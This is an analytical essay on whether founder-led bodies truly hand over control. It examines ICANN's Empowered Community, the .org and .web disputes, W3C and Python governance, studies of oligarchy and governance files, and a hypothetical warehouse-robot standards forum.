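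Founders can decide faster than councils, but Berners-Lee took about as long on EME as the council did on digital credentials. He ruled less than four months after W3C sent EME to members for review. Both he and the council had to read objections and write reasons. Mullenweg was faster because he did neither, and the court then had to reverse much of what he had done.

Python's council is quicker than W3C's partly because it is a standing body. For every objection, W3C has to decide again who will sit on the council and find a time when more than 20 busy people can meet. In return, W3C's councils have a broader range of expertise, which matters when a ruling affects competing browsers, governments and advertisers. Python's council mostly makes decisions about one piece of software that its voters maintain themselves.

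A W3C council might well have approved EME too, since the members who elect most of the council backed Berners-Lee by almost two to one. It would not have given fuller reasons than he did, because he had already answered every group of objections in his ruling. The advantage of a council is that the losing side would have had some part in choosing the people who ruled against it, and could have tried to replace them at the next election.

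W3C has the strongest protection against large employers. If two employees of one company vote together on a W3C council, they count as one person among up to two dozen, while on Python's council they would have two of the three votes needed for a majority. W3C's rule does not cover alliances between companies that share an interest, as browser makers sometimes do, and confidential deliberations make such alliances hard to spot. WordPress is the most exposed because the person who decides disputes runs one of the largest companies in its market.

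The risk that disputes go undecided depends heavily on how the founder leaves. Van Rossum resigned without a successor, so Python's developers had to design and elect a government while disputed changes waited. Berners-Lee stayed in office while W3C tried out five councils, so the people involved could discover that nobody knew who was supposed to do what next and fix it before they lost the Director. W3C also let its councils delegate a case instead of deciding it themselves, although that returned the final word to one person in the case where it was probably most contentious.

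WordPress has avoided deadlock because Mullenweg is willing to decide. If he left as suddenly as van Rossum did, he would still own the website, and the developers could not take control of it by holding an election. Python's developers had an easier start because the Python Software Foundation, a charity whose members elect its board, already held the language's trademarks when van Rossum resigned.

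## Giving members power to overrule or remove the board: ICANN since 2016

Python's core developers can dismiss their council by a two-thirds vote. ICANN's participants gained comparable power over their board in 2016, when the US government let its last contract with ICANN expire. Five community groups hold this power, and most uses of it require several of them to agree. Since 2016 they have approved a few changes to ICANN's most protected rules, but they have never overturned a board decision or removed a director.

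### What the US government could still do

By 2014 the US government seldom interfered with ICANN, but it still could. ICANN did the IANA work under a contract with the Commerce Department's NTIA, which could have moved the work elsewhere. NTIA also approved each change to the root zone, the master file that lists every top-level domain, after ICANN checked the request and before Verisign, which runs .com, edited the file.

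Rosenzweig (2021) notes in *The IANA Transition at Five* that NTIA used this power of review infrequently. The power mattered mainly as a threat, because ICANN could have lost the contract if its board behaved badly enough. A 2009 agreement also committed ICANN to regular reviews of its accountability, its security work and its effect on competition, though ICANN could cancel the agreement at any time.

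The US government had planned since 1998 to hand over this role, and events made it harder to keep. At a UN telecommunications conference in 2012, some governments pushed for more control over internet policy. The next year, Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. ICANN had nothing to do with the surveillance, but it fostered mistrust of the US role in running the internet, according to Drazek, Carter and colleagues, seven people who worked on the handover.

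In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its oversight role once ICANN's community had produced a plan. The plan needed broad support, had to keep the domain name system secure and open, and could not replace NTIA with another government or an organisation of governments.

The announcement surprised most people at ICANN, and many doubted that the board would behave well without a supervisor. A working group spent about two years designing safeguards and tested them against 38 imagined crises, from insolvency to capture by governments or powerful companies. In one scenario ICANN cancelled the 2009 agreement, so the group moved the reviews it promised into the bylaws to protect them.

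### Why ICANN has no legal members

Californian law lets the members of a non-profit corporation vote directors out, sue on the corporation's behalf and vote to dissolve it. The working group at first favoured making the community ICANN's only legal member, which would have given it all of these rights. ICANN's board objected, and the group dropped the idea. BTW Media's *ICANN's articles without members* describes this as a deliberate choice.

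ICANN adopted a design that makes the community its "sole designator". A designator chooses directors and can remove them, but has a member's other rights only if the bylaws add them. The working group added specific rights, so the community can block a budget, for example, but can't dissolve ICANN.

The designator is the Empowered Community, a separate non-profit association of five groups:

- the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), which represents the regional registries that hand out internet addresses
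- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), for the managers of domains such as .ca
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), for domains such as .com, which includes registries, registrars, businesses and non-profit groups
- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for individual users
- the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), for governments

Each group has one vote, whatever its size. The association can't own property, employ staff or propose a bylaw change, and its five representatives may only relay their groups' decisions. ICANN's committees on security and on root servers have no vote.

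These changes gave individual users some influence. When ALAC replaced public elections in 2002, it could only advise. It now has a vote in the Empowered Community, and the user organisations behind it choose one director. An individual can ask any of the five groups to challenge the board, but each group decides under its own rules whether to take up the request.

### How the community can overrule the board

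ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) lists the board decisions that the community can reject. They include budgets, operating and strategic plans, ordinary bylaw changes and certain decisions about the IANA functions. A rejection goes through four steps:

1. The board gives notice of its decision. For 21 days, anyone can petition one of the five groups to reject it.
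2. A group that accepts a petition has until seven days after that period ends to find another group that supports it. Otherwise the case ends.
3. ICANN holds a public forum within the next 21 days. Directors and staff are expected to attend and answer questions, but the forum decides nothing.
4. Each group then has 21 days to support the rejection, object to it or abstain. Silence counts as abstention.

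The whole process can take 70 days, or longer if the groups wait for ICANN's next public meeting to hold the forum. The number of groups required depends on the decision.

| Power | Groups needed to reach a forum | Groups needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws or articles, or a sale of nearly all ICANN's assets | None, the forum is automatic | 3, with no more than 1 objecting |
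| Reject a budget, a plan or certain IANA decisions | 2 | 4, with no more than 1 objecting |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | 2 | 3, with no more than 1 objecting |
| Remove a director chosen by the Nominating Committee | 2 | 3, with no more than 1 objecting |
| Remove a director chosen by one of the groups | Only the group that chose the director | Three quarters within that group |
| Remove every director except the president | 3 | 4, with no more than 1 objecting |
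| Start a community reconsideration request or independent review | 2 | 3, with no more than 1 objecting |

ICANN's own *Empowered Community Overview of Procedures* (2017) gives four groups as the threshold for rejecting an ordinary bylaw change, but the bylaws require three.

Rejecting a budget takes the votes of four of the five groups, so two groups can prevent it just by staying silent. But when a decision takes only three votes, two groups can block it only if both object. If the governments' committee usually abstains, as it did on the bylaw changes of July 2026, rejecting a budget takes the votes of all four other groups.

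The governments' committee cannot vote when the community challenges a board decision based on the committee's own consensus advice. A challenge that would normally need support from four groups then needs only three. This stops governments from advising the board to do something and then voting to protect that decision.

If a budget is rejected, the bylaws provide for a caretaker budget that keeps ICANN running. It pays staff, rent and existing contracts but leaves out the disputed spending.

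If the board ignores a valid community decision, the groups can take the dispute to mediation and then to independent review, where outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its own rules. ICANN has to pay the whole cost, including the community's lawyers, and if it loses, it has to comply within 30 days. The community can also enforce its rights in court.

### A petition that lasted eight days

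The bylaws require ICANN to carry out "Specific Reviews" of its accountability, its security work, the directory of domain registrants, and the effect of new top-level domains on competition. In February 2026 ICANN (2026) asked for comments on a proposal to remove the duty to start these reviews while the community discussed a new system. The board approved the change on 3 May. The Number Resource Organization, the joint body of the regional address registries, sent its members a notice describing the change as a "temporary pause and reset mechanism".

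ALAC received a petition against the change and took it up on 1 June, the last day allowed. Its chair, Jonathan Zuck, called the amendment "an unacceptable erosion of ICANN's accountability mechanisms" (*ALAC Rejection Action Petition Notice*). By then ICANN was already late with its reviews. In a letter asking the other groups for support, Zuck suggested that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way" (*ALAC's Rejection Action Permission*, 2026).

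This is a reasonable position, because a board whose delay breaks a rule has to keep explaining itself, and anyone can point to the rule. Once the board has changed the rule to permit the delay, critics can no longer cite a violation.

The other groups had until the end of 8 June to respond (ICANN, 2026). The address registries asked their regional communities, and ASO (2026) reported that nobody had written in favour of the petition. The country-code group's council held a special meeting and declined to support it. The other two groups did not offer support by the deadline.

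On 9 June the Empowered Community's administrators closed the case, according to BTW Media. The petition never reached a forum, so no director had to defend the amendment there.

ALAC had needed the support of only one more group to get that far. The address registries' reply expressed a lack of interest, not approval of what the board had done, which shows how hard it can be to get that support. The people who allocate internet addresses have little to gain from a review of consumer choice in domain names. Requiring one other group to care enough to act within a week works well in an emergency, but badly when oversight declines slowly.

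On the same day, the board proposed two changes to fundamental bylaws, both about how customers monitor the IANA functions. These followed a different procedure because they needed the community's consent to take effect. ICANN held a forum on 11 June, and the Empowered Community Administration then certified the four groups' approval.

According to ICANN's *Draft Bylaws Playbook* (2025), fundamental bylaws cover ICANN's mission, the choice of directors, its accountability mechanisms and its duty to support the IANA functions. Most other bylaws, including the rules on Specific Reviews, are standard bylaws. The working group had moved the reviews into the bylaws so that ICANN could not cancel them at will, but gave them only the weaker protection of standard bylaws. The board could therefore suspend them unless three groups voted to stop it.

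### Which powers the community has used

The community has mostly used its power of approval. In 2017 it considered moving requests for reconsideration to a new board committee, and Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* describes the forum on that proposal. It approved changes to the IANA rules in 2023 and 2026. A proposal on how complaints about ICANN's grant programme would work went to the groups in November 2024. The community also formally appoints every director except the president, but it only confirms names that others have chosen.

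ALAC has tested the more confrontational powers twice. Before the 2026 petition, it tried in June 2025 to start a community request for reconsideration after the board again postponed the fourth accountability review. No other group joined within the 21 days allowed. The country-code group said it shared ALAC's concern about delays but wanted to rethink the reviews before starting another one.

In 2022 Drazek and colleagues wrote that the community had not yet been worried enough to use any of its powers. They took this as evidence that the reforms were careful and rigorous. They must have meant the powers to reject, remove or sue, since the community had already held its first approval forum.

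An unused power can still work if the board avoids decisions that might provoke its use. BTW Media points out that outsiders can't easily tell such deterrence from a procedure that is too difficult to use. The two failed petitions suggest that the procedure is too difficult, at least for ordinary disagreements. In 2025 the country-code managers agreed that there was a problem, but the complaint ended without a forum. The petitions are much weaker evidence of how the groups would react to a board that stole money or seized control of a country's domain, the kind of crisis the working group had in mind.

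### The sale of .org

The proposed sale of the .org registry was a better test of the board's independence, because it involved people who had worked at ICANN and a great deal of money. The Internet Society had run .org since 2003 through a subsidiary, Public Interest Registry. In 2019 ICANN renewed the registry's contract and removed its price caps, despite opposing comments from more than 3,000 people and organisations.

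That November the Internet Society agreed to sell the subsidiary to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion, of which Ethos planned to borrow $360 million. A former chief executive of ICANN was involved with Ethos. Rosenzweig found no clearly provable conflict of interest but thought the deal had "a faint odor of insider dealing".

The Internet Society argued that the sale would give it a secure income for its charitable work. Critics feared that a company that had to repay a loan and make a profit would raise prices or cut services. Ethos offered to limit price rises to an average of 10 per cent a year for eight years, which would still have let the price more than double.

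The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of ownership. ALAC opposed the sale, as did a coalition of more than 800 non-profit organisations, an association of state charity regulators, the UN's human rights office and several members of Congress.

On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, wrote to ICANN questioning whether the sale would comply with state law. His office supervises ICANN because it is a California charity. The board refused consent on 30 April, citing the loan and the change from a non-profit owner to one that would have to serve investors.

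The Empowered Community's powers played no part in this. It cannot reject ICANN's consent to the sale of a registry, and its right to approve asset sales covers only ICANN's own assets. If ICANN had approved the sale, the Community could have asked the board to reconsider, but that would have required the support of three groups and returned the decision to the same directors.

Outside pressure better explains why ICANN refused the .org sale. Rosenzweig believes that only the attorney general's late intervention appeared to sway the board, and the best evidence is how ICANN treated other objections at the time. It had removed the .org price limits against the wishes of most people who commented, and in March 2020 it approved higher .com prices despite even greater opposition. But it refused the .org sale fifteen days after a letter from the attorney general, who could take it to court.

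The campaign still mattered, because the charities' objections gave the attorney general a reason to look at the sale. Rosenzweig also credits the wider community with stopping it. But the campaigners persuaded ICANN through the attorney general, a public authority outside ICANN, much as Auerbach had needed a judge's ruling to see its accounts.

The protection of .org from sale also depended on ICANN remaining in California. After 2016 a group of governments led by Brazil argued that ICANN should become immune from US law or leave the country, but the working party on the question closed in June 2018 without agreeing to this. If Brazil had succeeded, California's attorney general would probably have had no authority over the sale. The attorney general kept that authority after the federal government gave up its contract with ICANN in 2016.

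### Reviews that ICANN stopped starting

ICANN's bylaws require an accountability review at least every five years. The third review team began work in 2019 and reported in May 2020. It recommended suspending the security and directory reviews until the next accountability review could decide what to do with them. The board then postponed that review, which was due by 2024, so there was no team to decide whether to restart the other two.

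ICANN wanted to change the review system because participants complained that it was too complicated and took too much of their time, and because earlier recommendations had piled up. In May 2025 the board told staff to start designing a new programme. Community leaders wrote a charter for a group called the Review of Reviews, which would evaluate all the reviews, and it started work that September. The group has 20 members, two from each of ICANN's seven supporting organisations and advisory committees, two from the board, two from the staff and two outside experts.

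ICANN's *Review of Reviews Draft Report* (2026), published on 25 June, proposes:

- an accountability review every five years, on topics that at least five of the seven groups endorse
- a review of ICANN's whole structure about every 15 years, although some participants want 10
- extra reviews on demand, which two groups could propose but five would have to support
- a standing committee to check topics, costs and timing before a review begins

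The best part of the draft is its limit on delaying accountability reviews. Postponing a review would take the agreement of five groups the first time, for at most 18 months, and six groups the second time, for at most 12 months. The board could no longer postpone a review of itself on its own.

In other ways the proposal would loosen the schedule. The five years would run from the board's decision on the previous review, or from a year after the board received the report if it had not decided by then. If a review took its full 12 months, up to seven years could pass between the start of one review and the start of the next, even without a postponement. With both postponements, the gap could reach nine and a half years.

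The board and staff would also have more influence over reviews. Today a review team can have up to 21 community members and one board member. Under the proposal it would have 21 community members, three board members and three staff, so the organisation under review would fill six of 27 seats, up from one of 22. Board members and staff would also sit on the committee that recommends topics and postponements.

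Under the draft, users would find it hard to obtain reviews on demand, because ALAC would need four allies and could not find one in 2025 or 2026.

The draft then went out for public comment. The seven groups, the board and the staff must be asked to support a final version before the board acts on it, and the bylaws will have to change again. ICANN's duty to start the old reviews stays suspended while this work continues.

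According to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, the board must convene a review of the IANA functions at least every five years, and a committee of customers checks the service every month. Fundamental bylaws protect both the reviews and the monthly checks. The organisations that depend on IANA every day therefore have more reliable oversight than the internet users who depend on the board's judgement.

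### Winning a case without winning the domain

Someone harmed by ICANN can ask for independent review without the community's help. Murphy, who writes the domain industry news site Domain Incite, counted more than 20 such cases in 16 years and called ICANN's record in them "not great". The arbitrators are evidently willing to rule against ICANN, but winners have complained about what they received.

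The best-known case concerned .web, a possible rival to .com. In 2016 Nu Dotco won the right to run it at auction, bidding $135 million. Verisign had secretly agreed to pay for the bid and take over the domain afterwards. Afilias, the second-highest bidder, complained that this broke the auction rules. ICANN's staff learned of the agreement soon after the auction but didn't tell Afilias, and the board twice declined to examine the complaint.

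In May 2021 the arbitrators ruled that ICANN had broken its articles and bylaws by failing to deal with the complaint, and sent the question back to the board. ICANN had to pay more than $1.5 million in costs. In 2023 the board found that Nu Dotco had not broken the rules. Afilias's successor, Altanovo, began another review, then withdrew it in July 2026, ten years after the auction.

Sophia Bekele, the founder of DotConnectAfrica, describes a similar experience in CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*. Her company won a review over .africa in 2015 but never got the domain. When the company took ICANN to court, ICANN argued that the company should have asked for another review. She thinks future applicants should ask, "If I prove ICANN got it wrong, what exactly can I win?"

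In the Altanovo case, she reports, ICANN argued that arbitrators had no authority to order the steps that would have given Altanovo .web. The bylaws support this argument, since the powers they list for arbitrators include declaring that ICANN broke its rules and recommending that it hold off on a decision, but not awarding a domain. The position also makes some practical sense, because the 2021 ruling was about ICANN's failure to investigate, and taking .web from the highest bidder would have required a finding that the bidder had cheated.

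Bekele's argument about cost and delay is stronger. A decision is supposed to take six months, but the first .web case took about two and a half years. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, and few small applicants can afford to do so for that long. Applicants for new domains in 2026 also had to give up much of their right to sue ICANN before they knew what a dispute might be about.

Slow reform made these problems worse. The bylaws call for a standing panel of at least seven trained arbitrators, which should save the parties from finding new ones for each case. In February 2022, ICANN selected seven community representatives to help choose them. The board approved 12 arbitrators in January 2024, after what Murphy (2024), in *ICANN picks its first ever Supreme Court*, called a decade of foot-dragging. ICANN named them that September. One was African and the rest were North American or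 European, according to Murphy (2024), in *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges*. The panel was meant to serve the whole internet but had no members from Asia or Latin America.

### Has the domain industry captured ICANN?

Registries run top-level domains, and registrars sell names within them to the public. Both need contracts with ICANN, and their fees provide nearly all its income. For .com, Verisign pays ICANN about 25 cents a year for each of roughly 160 million names. That comes to about $40 million, more than a quarter of ICANN's annual budget of around $145 million.

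This dependence gives ICANN a reason to keep Verisign happy, but Verisign can't easily use it to pressure ICANN. Unlike a company that supports Partnership on AI, Verisign can't stop paying without breaking the contract that lets it run .com. The money also ultimately comes from people who register names, and they have no say in the contract.

The strongest evidence of capture concerns prices. In January 2020 ICANN proposed to let Verisign raise the wholesale price of .com names by 7 per cent in each of four years, or 31 per cent in total. ICANN received more than 9,000 comments, over 98 per cent of which opposed the change. Its staff finished a summary on 26 March, and the chief executive announced the next day that he would sign. Verisign separately agreed to give ICANN $20 million over five years for work on domain name system security.

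Some of those objections came from domain name traders who wanted to protect their profits. ICANN also had a defence, because the Commerce Department has a separate agreement with Verisign and had agreed in 2018 to allow the increases. ICANN said that regulating the price was the government's job, while the government had said it expected ICANN to protect the public interest, and Verisign benefited from both positions.

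Other cases are less one-sided. The board refused the .org sale, which would have made a lot of money for people with close ties to the industry. ICANN's inaction in the .web dispute helped Verisign, but the company that complained was another registry. Companies in the industry share an interest in high prices and light regulation, but they compete over who gets a valuable domain.

Scholars have also disagreed about how well the reforms worked. Twenty years after publishing his critical history of ICANN's founding, Milton Mueller was one of the seven people who, with Drazek, judged that the 2016 reforms appeared to be working as intended. Mueller's agreement carries some weight because he had been a persistent critic, but Drazek worked for Verisign, and their assessment mainly covered governance procedures, not prices. Rosenzweig, whose clients also came from the industry, was more critical,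 concluding that ICANN had kept the domain name system running but was increasingly free of influence from its own community.

Rosenzweig's diagnosis fits the evidence better than the view that the industry has fully captured ICANN. If it had, ICANN would have approved the .org sale, and its arbitrators would not keep ruling against it. But the industry usually gets what it wants on prices, where its interests are united and ICANN prefers not to regulate.

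The rules of the Empowered Community make this harder to correct. The generic names group's council normally needs a majority in each of its two houses to act. Registries and registrars form one of those houses, so they can keep the group from joining a challenge. The other four groups could still act without it, but the community has no power to reject a contract or a price increase, even if all five groups oppose it. It can ask the board to reconsider, or ask arbitrators whether ICANN broke its bylaws, though a bad price does not necessarily violate them.

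## Testing whether control has really passed

ICANN's community groups have never used their power to remove directors, so its bylaws alone don't show how much that power matters. In any handover, formal rules establish who is entitled to decide, but who actually decides also depends on things bylaws seldom cover, such as who pays the staff and who comes to the meetings.

### The iron law of oligarchy

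The best-known argument for distrusting formal rules comes from Robert Michels, a German-born Italian sociologist. In *Political Parties* (1911) he tried to explain why parties committed to democracy ended up with a few permanent leaders. He argued that a large party can't have every member vote on everything, so it appoints people to run it. They learn how the organisation works and control its money and information, which makes them hard to replace. They also come to depend on their posts, so they protect the organisation even when its members want something else. Michels thought this happened in every large organisation, however democratic its beginnings, and called it the iron law of oligarchy, or rule by a few.

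Michels expected democratic organisations to end up controlled by a small group of leaders who rise from within. A founder-controlled body starts out under the control of a small group. If he was right, a handover may only replace that group with another, so anyone checking whether control has passed has to watch the founders' successors as well as the founders.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the iron law of oligarchy on wikis, websites that visitors can edit. They started with 76,473 wikis hosted by the company Wikia, many of them about games, films and television. They kept the 1 per cent with the most contributors, removed those with corrupted records, and followed the remaining 683 week by week until April 2010. Wikis are a demanding test because authority on them is easy to share. A wiki can have any number of administrators, who can delete pages and block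 people.

The results matched Michels's prediction in three ways:

- Larger wikis were less likely to appoint new administrators. Each doubling in the number of contributors cut the odds of an appointment in a given week by about 14 per cent, after allowing for the wiki's age, activity and existing administrators.
- Administrators did more of the editing on the pages where a wiki sets its policies.
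- Administrators more often undid the work of experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill took this as a sign that the leaders' interests were moving away from those of the members.

The last two effects are small, a fraction of an edit per week on a typical wiki, and an administrator may also undo an experienced contributor's edit because the edit is bad. The finding about appointments is more useful here. Membership growth on these wikis was associated with fewer new leaders, so it is poor evidence of shared control.

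Companies in a standards body may resist a small leadership more effectively than fans who write about a television series, because the companies have lawyers and products to protect, while fans have little at stake and can easily leave. The iron law of oligarchy also has exceptions. Konieczny studied how Wikipedia makes decisions and found many factors that prevent or slow oligarchy there. Shaw and Hill mention the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that kept a strong democratic culture into the 1950s. Two rival parties competed for its offices, so members always had an alternative to the current leaders.

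The few people who gain control may not be founders, and their motives may not be financial. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares Wikipedias in the Serbo-Croatian languages, lists personal and ideological motives for capture alongside financial ones and describes volunteer communities as inherently vulnerable to it. A test that covers only founders would miss capture by anyone else.

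### What rulebooks can show

Many open-source projects publish their rules in a file called GOVERNANCE.md on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. In *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared the first and latest versions of these files in 637 projects. They used software to identify who each rule was about, what it covered, and whether it was a permission or an obligation. They then grouped the people and bodies into 20 kinds of role, such as maintainers, contributors and project leads.

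They used two measures. The count, *K*, is the number of roles that appear in at least two rules. Entropy, *H*, shows how evenly the rules are spread across roles:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of rules that concern a particular role, and the sum covers all roles. Entropy is zero if every rule concerns the same role and rises as the rules spread more evenly over more roles.

Suppose a project's first file has eight rules and its latest has 16:

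| Role | Rules in first file | Rules in latest file |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | 6 | 8 |
| Project lead | 2 | 2 |
| Contributors | 0 | 4 |
| Steering committee | 0 | 2 |

The count rises from 2 to 4. In the first file the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so entropy is 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81. In the latest file the shares are 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125, so entropy is 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.5 + 0.375 = 1.75. The founder may have given up nothing, even though both measures suggest that authority has spread widely. The two rules about the project lead could be that the lead appoints the steering committee and can overrule any decision.

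Noori and colleagues found much smaller changes than in this example. The average number of roles rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the average number of types of action from 3.86 to 4.46. More than half of each increase disappeared when they compared equal numbers of rules from each version, so much of it came from files getting longer. Entropy rose from 1.78 to 1.87 for roles and from 1.91 to 1.98 for actions. The share of rules about oversight bodies grew from 1.6 to 2.7 per cent, although one or two changes like this could occur by chance among the 20 roles compared. The share about project leads did not change significantly.

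In these files, permissions outnumbered prohibitions by about 40 to one, but a rule that limits a founder often has to be a prohibition.

The evidence is also limited because only 279 of the 637 projects had versions from different days, and the main results rest on between 144 and 266 projects, depending on the measure. Noori and colleagues list the gap between written rules and actual behaviour as the main limitation of their study. A longer, more balanced governance file is consistent with a handover, but a founder can easily write one without giving up control.

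*Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023) examines how far practice follows the rules in 208 projects in the Apache Incubator, a programme that prepares software projects to join the Apache Software Foundation. It compares the foundation's 422 rules with more than 700,000 emails between developers. Topics with more rules did not get significantly more routine activity (a correlation of 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match), but developers described their work on those topics in words closer to the rules (a correlation of 0.74). About a quarter of the rules hardly came up.

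Written rules therefore influence some of what people do, but they are a poor guide to what a community spends its time on. Even the stronger result has limits, because people can use the language of a rule without obeying it. Apache doesn't rely on documents alone. Before a project can graduate, the people with the right to change its code must come from at least three companies or other organisations, which an outsider can check.

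### One vote and 693 people

Each W3C member has one vote, but members can send as many representatives as they like to the groups where the work happens. Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, counted these representatives in July 2024. In chartered groups, which include those that write the standards, half the representatives came from 20 of 397 organisations. The Gini index, which runs from 0 (all participants have equal shares) to 1 (one participant has everything), was 0.68 for these groups and 0.44 for groups that anyone can join.

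Google had 693 representatives in the W3C, three times as many as Microsoft, which came second. That was about a fifth of all member representatives, by the study's figures. Google can follow more groups at once than a small company can, and its staff can make an idea look widely supported in discussions meant to end in consensus. Its nominee lost in the 2026 board election, but this influence doesn't depend on winning board elections.

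These numbers measure the capacity to influence standards rather than actual influence. A person on a group's list may never speak, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure who edited the standards or chaired the groups. They also found that W3C works as a patchwork of separate projects, and that large companies are much less prominent in some groups. They have no comparable figures from before 2023, so the study can't show whether leaving the hosts increased or reduced concentration.

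A body without corporate members can have the same problem. In the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's basic protocols, people take part as individuals. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) reports the criticism that companies have captured the IETF by employing those individuals. The companies have no formal votes, so an outsider would have to count how many participants each company employs to check the allegation.

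### Why approval is not the same as control

Another approach is to ask the people involved. In 2018 and 2019, two to three years after the US contract ended, Jongen and Scholte interviewed 529 people active in internet governance for *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021). They asked how much confidence people had in ICANN, on a scale from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

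| Group | Average confidence | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3.11 | 73% |
| Board | 3.00 | 100% |
| Community participants | 2.45 | 41% |
| Informed outsiders | 2.18 | 34% |

Confidence was generally lower among people less involved in ICANN. In a separate survey of 860 political, business and civic leaders, half gave no opinion on ICANN, and the rest averaged 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3. The community's score may be somewhat too high, since people who had lost faith in ICANN had less reason to give an interview. Without a similar survey from before 2016, nobody can say whether the handover raised or lowered confidence.

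A more serious difficulty is that people can approve of an institution without thinking it shares power fairly. *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022) analysed the answers of the 467 board members, staff and community participants in the survey. Large majorities saw substantial inequalities of influence at ICANN, and many thought these were a problem. Women and people from poorer regions tended to see larger inequalities. But these concerns were almost never associated with lower confidence in ICANN, except when they were about the power of particular countries or regions. Participants generally cared more about other things, such as whether ICANN was accountable and solved problems.

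A founder could therefore keep control of a body that works well and still get good survey results. The ICANN insiders gave their highest score, 3.14, to the IETF, the body that critics accuse of corporate capture. Surveys are better at giving early warning of trouble, because a gap between the board's confidence and the community's that widens over several surveys might mean members are about to leave.

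### Seven signs to check

A better test uses facts that a founder can't change just by rewriting the rules. Most are available from tax filings, trademark registers, election results and minutes.

| Sign | Outcome it indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of votes | Founder entrenchment, if they can block any rule change together | Founders may disagree, or newcomers may depend on them |
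| Largest funder's share of income | Weak independence and a risk of capture, if the body could not survive losing it | A long contract gives a funder less leverage than a yearly fee |
| Ownership of the name, website, software and contracts | Founder entrenchment, if a founder owns them | A neutral owner protects against founders but can become a new source of dependence |
| Contested elections | Independence, if sitting directors or founders' candidates sometimes lose | All the candidates may share one interest |
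| Decisions that went against a founder | Independence, if they took effect | Founders may give way on small matters and win the large ones |
| Removals that succeeded | Independence, if the person had a founder's support | Founders can use the same power to remove critics |
| Trends in membership and output | Stagnation, if both fall for several years | Growth can hide a closed leadership, and a finished standard needs little new work |

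If no decision has ever gone against a founder, the founder may be dominant, or the members may agree with the founder. Proposals that were withdrawn or delayed after a founder objected can help show which is true, because a powerful founder can often stop a proposal before it reaches a vote. Outsiders can't check this where a body doesn't publish its votes, as with Partnership on AI, and they should not assume that control has passed. Failed attempts at removal also matter. Two attempts that each fell one vote short suggest that the voting threshold protects someone, while a lack of any attempts is hard to interpret.

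The largest funder's share of income is more informative when considered with the body's reserves. The number of months a body could continue without a funder is roughly 12 times its reserves divided by the yearly shortfall the funder's departure would cause. A body that gets 40 per cent of its income from one company but holds two years' spending in reserve is safer than one that gets 20 per cent and has no reserves.

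None of the seven signs measures capture directly. To find it, an assessor has to sort the contested decisions by who gained from them, whether or not the winners were founders. C2PA's AI and platform companies, for example, include both founders and companies that joined later, so a count of founders' votes would miss an interest they share. The assessor should also weigh the winners' arguments, because a group that keeps winning may have better arguments.

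### A forum that looks open

Suppose five robot makers found the Lantern Forum to write safety standards for warehouse robots. Six years later, seven more members have joined. Each of the twelve has one vote, and together they elect all seven directors, with no reserved seats. Someone who read only the bylaws would conclude that the founders had handed over control.

| Sign | The forum's record | What it suggests |
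|---|---|---|
| Founders' votes | 5 of 12, or 42% | Shared control |
| Income | 35% from the largest funder, 88% from the five founders | Dependence on founders |
| Assets | One founder owns the name and website, another the testing software | Founder entrenchment |
| Elections | Eight candidates for seven seats, then seven for seven | Little competition |
| Decisions against founders | One in three years, never carried out | Founder entrenchment |
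| Removals | One attempt, which fell one vote short | Founder entrenchment |
| Membership and output | From nine members to twelve in three years, with four or five standards a year | No stagnation |

The forum receives $3 million a year. Each founder pays $400,000, and one of them also gives a $650,000 research grant. The newcomers pay $50,000 each. The forum spends $2.9 million a year and has $600,000 in reserve.

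If the largest funder left, income would fall to $1.95 million and the reserve would cover the shortfall for seven to eight months. If all five founders left, the reserve would last less than three months. The seven newcomers hold most of the votes, but if they all left, the forum would lose only $350,000 a year and could continue for more than two years.

Two years ago the newcomers proposed publishing every robot's test results and won the vote seven to five, with all five founders against. One founder, who owns the software that produces the results, then refused the consent its licence requires for publication. Fourteen months later the forum published averages that named no companies. The recorded vote is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it looks.

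The newcomers then tried to remove the chair, a founder's employee who had declined to look for other software. Removal takes two thirds of the members, or eight votes, and the newcomers had seven, so the five founders together can block it.

Together, the money, the assets and the failed removal are strong evidence of founder entrenchment. The evidence for capture is weaker because it rests on one decision, to keep the results secret, which served the founders at the expense of safety, the forum's stated purpose. An assessor would want to see who won the next few disputes before concluding that the forum had been captured. The growth in membership rules out stagnation for now, but it doesn't show that control has passed.

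If the founders answered their critics by having two of the five give up their votes, the newcomers would hold seven of the ten remaining votes, enough to remove the chair. But the new chair would still need the same software, and the test results would stay secret. If the founders instead kept all five votes but gave the software to the forum, the newcomers' original decision could take effect at once. The founders' only remaining leverage would be to stop funding the forum, which would close it within three months.
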